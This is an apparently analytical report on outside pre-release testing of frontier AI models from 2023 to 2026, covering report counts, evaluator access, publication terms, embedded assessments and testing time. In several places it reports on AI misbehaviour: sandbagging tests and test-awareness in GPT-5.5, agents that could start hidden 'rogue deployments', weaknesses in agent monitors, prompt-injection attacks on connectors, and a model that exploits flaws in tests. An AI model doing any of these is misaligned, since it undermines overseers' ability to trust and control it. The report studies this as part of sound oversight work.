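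METR's own list supports the main finding. It contains no reports between 17 March 2023 and 7 August 2024, a gap of nearly 17 months in which OpenAI launched GPT-4o and Anthropic launched Claude 2, Claude 3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Commenters on the post offered some reasons for the gap. One, who appeared to have inside knowledge of the early work with Anthropic, recalled that the company was rebuilding its systems, which made it hard to keep a model running for outsiders, and that both sides kept changing their points of contact. Another said that someone at a leading developer considered outside evaluators slow and worse than the company's own staff at drawing out what a model could do. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that practical obstacles mattered as well as reluctance.

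### Which companies lag

OpenAI has the longest entry in the Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025. Anthropic's entry, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, names two outside testers, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Both looked for misalignment by checking whether the model would try to preserve itself, deceive people strategically or behave differently when it noticed a test. They sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce. The entry lists no outside test of the model's skill in biology or cyberattack, though Anthropic may have arranged some that the entry doesn't include.

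Google DeepMind's outside testers covered autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and risks to society. The company paid them and let them choose their methods. Their deepest access was to Preview 05-06, a version Google had released as a public preview in May 2025. "Before release" here may therefore mean before the general release in June, by which time many people were already using the model.

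xAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing Grok-4 before the company deployed it widely to its own staff. That would be earlier than for GPT-5. xAI also said that evaluators could publish after a company review. But since nobody knows who they were, nobody can look for their reports. In the institute's earlier survey, one company said that it used outside evaluators but preferred "not to disclose their identities".

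Meta's entry for Llama 4 contains the least information of the five. Brundage and colleagues, who considered a wider range of evidence, rank the companies similarly. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as having continuing relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind as using outside evaluators but disclosing less about it, and Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral as "more variable". They also note that few outsiders assess Chinese models. Z.ai is a partial exception in the institute's index. It said it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry, and that outsiders had tested for scheming and cyberattack before wide internal use.

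Companies can also be compared by what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Most of the companies left themselves discretion over large decisions. The scores cover all of risk management, not only outside testing, and a company can do more than its framework commits it to.

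### METR's yearly series

METR's list is the most consistent series because METR alone keeps it and labels its entries the same way throughout. It shows one report made in partnership with a developer in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025 and two in 2026. The 2025 figure excludes three reports on Chinese models.

There is evidence that METR tested the model before release for six of these twelve reports. Five are dated the day the model came out, so METR must have done at least some of the work beforehand. They cover o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini (in one report), GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The sixth, on GPT-4 and Claude, appeared three days after GPT-4's release, but OpenAI's account and the 2024 tally both place the work before that release.

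Four more reports came out well after launch. METR reported on GPT-4o after three months, on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet after four, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet after more than five weeks. A single report in January 2025 covered o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released the previous autumn or winter. Some of this testing may still have happened before launch, since a late report can describe early testing. The list also does not show whether the two reports from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, describe testing before launch.

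All five same-day reports are on OpenAI models. None of the three reports on Anthropic's models from 2024 and 2025 appeared at launch. The list has no partnership report on a model from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models.

The rise from three reports in 2024 to six in 2025 is also smaller than it seems, because the January 2025 report covered two models released in 2024. By year of release, METR covered two launches in 2023, five in 2024 and five in 2025, counting o3 and o4-mini as one because they came out together. On that measure, coverage grew in 2024 and stayed flat in 2025.

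At least part of the drop to two in 2026 has a different cause, which is that METR lists some of its work separately from its model reports. This includes two "risk assessment exercises" it ran that year, one in February and March and another from August to October, on the risk that a company loses control of the AI it uses internally. METR's guidance for such work covers whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm without being caught, what past incidents reveal about the models' aims, and how much automation is speeding up the company's research. METR also lists its reviews of developers' own risk assessments under another heading.

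An exercise of this kind can cover a whole company and several models, including models the public cannot use. Adding the two exercises to the two reports would give four for 2026, still below six, but the total would mean little because the units are so different. Two is a fair count of METR's reports on individual models, but it understates how much outside scrutiny METR carried out that year.

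### Totals and rates per release

The next table counts only the named testers in the table of releases. A model tested by two organisations counts as two tests. METR's reports are listed by publication date.

| Year | Releases with a named tester | Named tests | Named tests per such release | METR partnership reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 2025 | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 6 |
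| 2026 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 | 2 |

GPT-5 accounts for nearly half of the tests in 2025. Without it, the average for that year is 2.0, which is still above the 2024 average, but by much less. The 2026 total covers only three releases, which is too few to show a decline.

These averages leave out every release that had no named tester, so measuring how common outside testing was requires a count of all launches. Excluding small and low-cost versions, OpenAI and Anthropic made about six major launches in 2024: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR eventually reported on five of them. In 2025 the two companies made about twelve, and METR again reported on five. It published no partnership report on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

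METR's yearly number of reports doubled but did not keep pace with releases from the two most open companies, so its coverage of their major launches fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. Which launches count as major is debatable, and the fall would be smaller if GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were treated as a minor update. Other evaluators filled some of the gaps, as UK AISI and Apollo Research did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

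OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in the first nine months of 2026, and METR's list has a report on one of the four. Some releases no longer get their own system card, so counting cards would understate the number of releases. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, added an appendix for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and added another for its Dots agents a week later.

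It would be unreasonable to expect nine outside evaluators for each of these, since a cheaper model built from the same materials may add little risk. The share of all releases tested by outsiders can therefore fall while scrutiny of the most important ones improves. For OpenAI's flagships, the number of named testers rose up to GPT-5, from one for GPT-4 to two for GPT-4o, three for o1, five for o3 and nine for GPT-5. No similar count is possible for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because their testers are not named.

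### How much testing is external, and who pays for it

Outside evaluations remain a minority of those that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 per cent were internal. On average, each card cited about seven evaluations, of which a little over two came from outside.

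These figures count evaluations, so an outsider that runs three tests on a model can count three times, and two outside evaluations per card may involve fewer than two outside organisations. The study describes the visible layer of outside evaluation as thin and finds that the same evaluators recur across developers, as they do in the table above. Its 68 per cent figure pools all the cards, so it cannot show whether the outside share has been growing.

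Outside evaluators get their money from the same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance. Some developers fund evaluators that help test their models. The map includes only disclosed funding, so there could be more such ties.

Epoch AI's *Support us* page gives examples of these ties. Epoch AI is a research organisation best known for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems used to test models. It lists work for OpenAI on developing FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025 and on auditing its data in 2026, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025. It has also built a software engineering benchmark for METR, an evaluator, and advised the EU AI Office, a regulator. Epoch AI is unusual mainly in publishing such a list, though the list may leave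 out jobs worth less than $30,000.

Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, while METR takes no fees but depends on free access, which a company could withdraw. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns, because the companies hold the privileged information.

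Philanthropists have covered part of the cost of independent assessment, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that their support is too unpredictable to sustain a large field of evaluators. It proposes instead that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that an evaluator's income would no longer depend on the company whose model it was testing.

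## Did evaluators get deeper access to models and companies?

By the end of 2026, outside evaluators working with OpenAI and Anthropic had much deeper access than ARC had to GPT-4. They mainly gained more information about the models and more freedom to publish. Few outsiders could inspect or modify a model's internals before release. The clearest evidence of deeper access at Google and Meta is a single exercise in early 2026. xAI has disclosed too little for a comparison.

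### A scale for access

"Access" can mean several things, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to separate them in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three aspects:

- **Model access** runs from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. A grey-box evaluator might see log-probabilities (the scores a model assigns to each possible next word) or activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer).
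- **Model information** includes facts about the training data, the planned deployment, the developer's own test results and its safeguards.
- **Evaluation time frame** runs from no time at all before release to more than 20 business days.

Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine model access with information.

| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
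| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels match these three standards, in that order, though they add that the standards may change. If they are right, a signatory releasing a minor update could satisfy the Code by giving evaluators black-box access and very little information.

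Their main argument for deeper access is that an evaluator who sees only outputs may miss a dangerous ability the model did not display. Log-probabilities make measurements less noisy, and the developer's own test results can reveal blind spots. More access can also correct a hurried evaluator's overestimate of a danger.

Objections to deeper access mostly concern security and staff time. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which developers keep secret. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for instance by offering selected internals through a controlled interface or appointing a liaison to save staff time. They concede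 that some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

Black-box access is a broad category on this scale. It includes querying a version of the model that never refuses and sometimes reading the model's written reasoning. Much of the visible progress since 2023 has been in this category.

### From plain querying to readable reasoning

ARC's test of GPT-4 belongs at AL1. Access at OpenAI changed little the next year. METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o after the company had launched the text version, so they had no access before that launch. Google had meanwhile let the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro turn off the model's safety filters.

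OpenAI fixed one of the weaknesses in ARC's test with o3 in April 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

For GPT-5, in August 2025, the organisations testing biological and cyber risk used versions both with and without safety mitigations, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results and agreed, where necessary, not to retain the testers' data. It let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR and Apollo Research have used chains of thought in OpenAI evaluations since then, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

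Apollo's later test of GPT-5.5 illustrates why access to a model's reasoning is useful. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo could therefore report good behaviour along with a reason to doubt that it would carry over to real use.

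On the scale, GPT-5 falls between AL1 and AL2. Evaluators received more than minimal information, but the access OpenAI describes is still black-box.

The outside review of gpt-oss does not fit any of the three levels, because the reviewers had a lot of information, including records of test runs, but did not repeat the experiments. Outsiders got white-box access to the ordinary model only when it was released for anyone to download.

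Anthropic tried something similar that autumn. It wrote a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage and asked METR to review it. METR (2025) describes receiving drafts with and without the redactions planned for the public version, then further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Because METR had seen the redacted passages, it could tell readers that the redactions were, on balance, justified, a judgement that readers of a system card cannot make themselves. However, METR was critiquing Anthropic's argument, not building its own case from scratch.

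These examples come from the two most open companies. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators across the field still received inconsistent model access, little time and limited information that they often could not verify.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers may use their work for research and academic publication only with OpenAI's written approval. The use must also be non-commercial and disclose no confidential information without advance permission.

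The agreement defines confidential information to include the outputs of any version or "snapshot" of a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. OpenAI may never release an early checkpoint, so results on it would apparently stay confidential even after the finished model came out. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by them would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

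Another, less restrictive excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on already public versions of the technology. OpenAI's right of approval therefore matters most for tests before release.

OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. But the published clause does not limit that review to confidentiality and accuracy, so as written it would let the company block a report because the findings were embarrassing.

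In at least one case, OpenAI made little use of its right to redact. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the public report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Other developers have disclosed little about their terms, apart from xAI's brief mention of a company review. The best comparison is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot's terms in detail.

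Each of the four companies gave METR its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. They also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the release of particular unpublished facts. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them.

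This was the first time METR had reported on work with Google's and Meta's internal models, and the terms were better than those in OpenAI's published contract. METR also disclosed weaknesses in the terms. Any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices.

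Despite that dependence, METR (2026) published a review in May 2026 that criticised Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research. METR said the report did "not adequately" support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about staff use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

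### Evaluators inside the companies

In all the arrangements so far, evaluators worked off the company's premises. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues describe an alternative in which outsiders usually work on site, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors already work this way.

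Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper access. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that no test at that stage could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a company's own use of a model, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work, but Barnes had already made the point about internal use in 2023.

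Few embedded assessments count as pre-deployment evaluations, because they mostly concern what happens inside a company. They show how deep outside scrutiny has become but provide little evidence of how many models outsiders test before release.

METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, in a collaboration initiated by an Anthropic employee. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that were new to Anthropic, which has since patched some of them. None severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received the full 26-page account, while the public got a much more general description.

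The second followed the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved between 26 June and 13 July. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. The three investigators published their report on 26 August and stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

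Charnock and colleagues note that the three investigators inside OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They had less model access than ARC had in 2023, although they could read records that ARC never saw.

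### Anthropic's standing arrangement

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded assessments in September 2026. Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

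A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". It named SecureBio as another evaluator and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A joint investment programme with a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI fits the idea of independence less well than METR's refusal to take money from AI companies.

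Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Syzov (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Anthropic provides laptops, office space and internal tools roughly on a par with those of its own risk teams, and encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

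METR's next two publications on Anthropic, both dated 5 November, show how much a company can still withhold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This is broader than the categories it had described three weeks earlier, so the report may have come under a different agreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

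In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review tells readers something they could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

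### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Two are new to this history: Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

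| Assessor | Subject | Staffing, length and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a further test of monitoring, agreed in outline | Two assessments |
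| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | On-site staff for six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using analysis of model internals | On-site researchers; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some publication |

On the January scale, these agreements go furthest in access to information. METR will be able to read records from the training run and from OpenAI's monitoring of it, and Apollo will see relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. METR's access to the model is largely sampling from checkpoints, which is still a form of querying. Goodfire's work on internals comes closest to white-box access, but its main audience is OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement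 looked much like contract work and cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The publication terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

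Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions.

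Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will see results only for released models, even though risks from internal use were a main argument for embedding evaluators.

### Is this employee-level access?

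Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but critics quickly said that the pilots offered much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If any other employee makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

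OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

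Both descriptions can be accurate, but the critics are right about the pledge. Even without industry standards, a company can compare an assessor's access with an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, and any further information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The OpenAI pilots do not meet that recommendation. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access, even though it has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

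OpenAI may still fulfil Altman's promise. It calls these agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but worried that the company was retreating from the promise, because its announcement didn't mention it and cited the White House Accord instead. As Anthropic describes it, its own arrangement with METR looks closer to employee-level access.

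### Did companies act on the findings?

Deeper access would matter less if companies ignored what evaluators found. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to check whether they do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

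The researchers then classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each reported an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding.

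They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. The study documents some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action for only one.

The 86 per cent figure measures public accountability, and the rate at which companies ignored findings could be far lower. A company may fix a problem without crediting the evaluator, or keep quiet about a new safeguard to avoid informing attackers. Anthropic, for example, patched some of the vulnerabilities that METR found there in March, but under the study's definition a patch counts only if the company itself documents it and credits the finding. A company might also have had a reasonable argument that its existing safeguards were enough.

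The study covers outside research in general, much of which anyone could do on a public model, so the figure is not a failure rate for pre-deployment testing either. If an evaluator finds a flaw before launch and the developer fixes it, the flaw may never appear in a published report. The method could therefore miss some of the cases in which outside testing worked best. Casper also co-wrote both papers on evaluator access and has long argued for deeper scrutiny, and other researchers might judge differently which responses were "proportionate".

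Still, companies publicized fixes for only 25 of the 179 findings, even though they have an obvious interest in doing so. The recorded effects of outside work tend to be modest. For instance, the gpt-oss reviewers influenced OpenAI's test methods, but OpenAI does not mention any resulting change to the model or its release in its account.

The Belfer Center study compares this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI evaluation needs formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides one part of this, since Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. But none of the terms Transluce lists requires OpenAI to act on the findings or respond to them publicly.

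## Did evaluators get more time before release?

Published figures do not show a steady increase in the time evaluators had before release. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the outside evaluators with published figures had from three working days to just over three weeks. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew until GPT-5 in August 2025, then roughly halved for the next OpenAI model it tested. UK AISI had about a week or less with each of three Claude models.

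### The published windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected it. He advises anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original documents. OpenAI's system cards and METR's publications confirm the figures for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the overall length of the GPT-5 test. The table relies on Chen's quotations for GPT-5's exact dates, GPT-5.5 and most of the Claude figures. The last column counts weekdays, including the first and last day of testing.

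| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time disclosed | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September | At most 5 |
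| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

The table leaves out METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR did most of that work in a single week but published it more than five weeks after the launch, so that week may have come after the release.

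No test in the table lasted 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of adequate time, though only as guidance. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially novel systems. The 30-day access period in the US executive order of June 2026 is about as long.

### Access, testing and time to act

A published figure may describe how long before launch an evaluator first got the model, how long the evaluator spent testing it, or how long the developer had between the results and the launch. The time spent testing limits how thorough the work can be, and the time left afterwards limits what the developer can do about a bad result without delaying the launch.

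METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

| Test | Business days from first access to release | Business days of testing | Business days left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on o1-preview | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| METR on GPT-5 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| UK AISI on Claude Opus 4.6 | Not disclosed | 3 | Not disclosed |

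METR reported on GPT-5 17 days after first getting access, three days short of the Code's 20 days for designing, running and analysing tests. The model was released 20 days after METR first got access, but the time before METR reported is the better comparison because the Code's figure is for the testing itself.

METR had five days with o1-preview, a quarter of the Code's figure, although the Code did not exist until ten months later. OpenAI had also given METR an early version of the model on 26 August and the smaller o1-mini on 28 August. Counting from 26 August and excluding a public holiday, METR had ten business days. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 per cent of the Code's figure, which had been public for about half a year by then.

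Two or three business days are probably enough to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but not to retrain a model. In one test of GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services, with prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. In response, OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release, and planned further work on other risks. These changes were to the software around the model, which a company can usually change faster than the model itself.

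A long access period can also involve little testing. OpenAI gave its red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, but individual testers may not have tested throughout that period. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports that over 400 outside testers and experts worked more than 5,000 hours, an average of roughly 12 hours each.

### Two lengths for one test

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR's report, as Chen quotes it, says three weeks. Fifteen business days are three weeks, so OpenAI may have counted only business days. The two organisations may instead have used different start or end dates. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 business days, about half of what the Code suggests.

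METR considered the time short on either count. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it did the testing "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. Since the length of a well-documented test is uncertain by up to a week, differences of a day or two elsewhere in the table mean very little.

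### What evaluators could not finish

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In their view, that is enough time to use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually not enough to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests.

When METR tested o1-preview before its release, the model did no better than the best public model on METR's main tasks. But small changes to the scaffold raised its performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not set a confident upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. OpenAI released the model three days after the testing ended.

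METR's published day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, shows how quickly a nominal two weeks can shrink. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the later one as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from some results on the early checkpoint, METR collected everything in its report after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November, so it had three business days to gather the results for that version.

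For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run the different scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. It did not think these gaps would change its conclusion that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

Longer windows also take up the developer's staff time and may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a good deal during 20 business days. If METR had started on Codex-Max two weeks earlier, it would probably have spent that time on a version that differed more from the one OpenAI released. To give evaluators a long window with the final model, a company has to delay its release.

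Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, then launched the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight business days, and Chen notes that Apollo indicated its testing window was shorter than the gap before launch. Anthropic explained in the model's card, which Chen quotes, that Apollo expected the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time" to develop.

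Apollo's decision is the clearest case in these records of an evaluator with access deciding that it could not reach a useful conclusion in time. A count of organisations that received the model before launch would still include Apollo. The decision does not mean that Apollo found the model unsafe. It is uncertain whether 20 business days would have been enough, because Apollo would have had to develop the experiments first.

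The same number of days may also allow less testing as models improve. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt at a task, the largest budget it had used. By June 2026, cheating was also a serious problem for METR's tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold.

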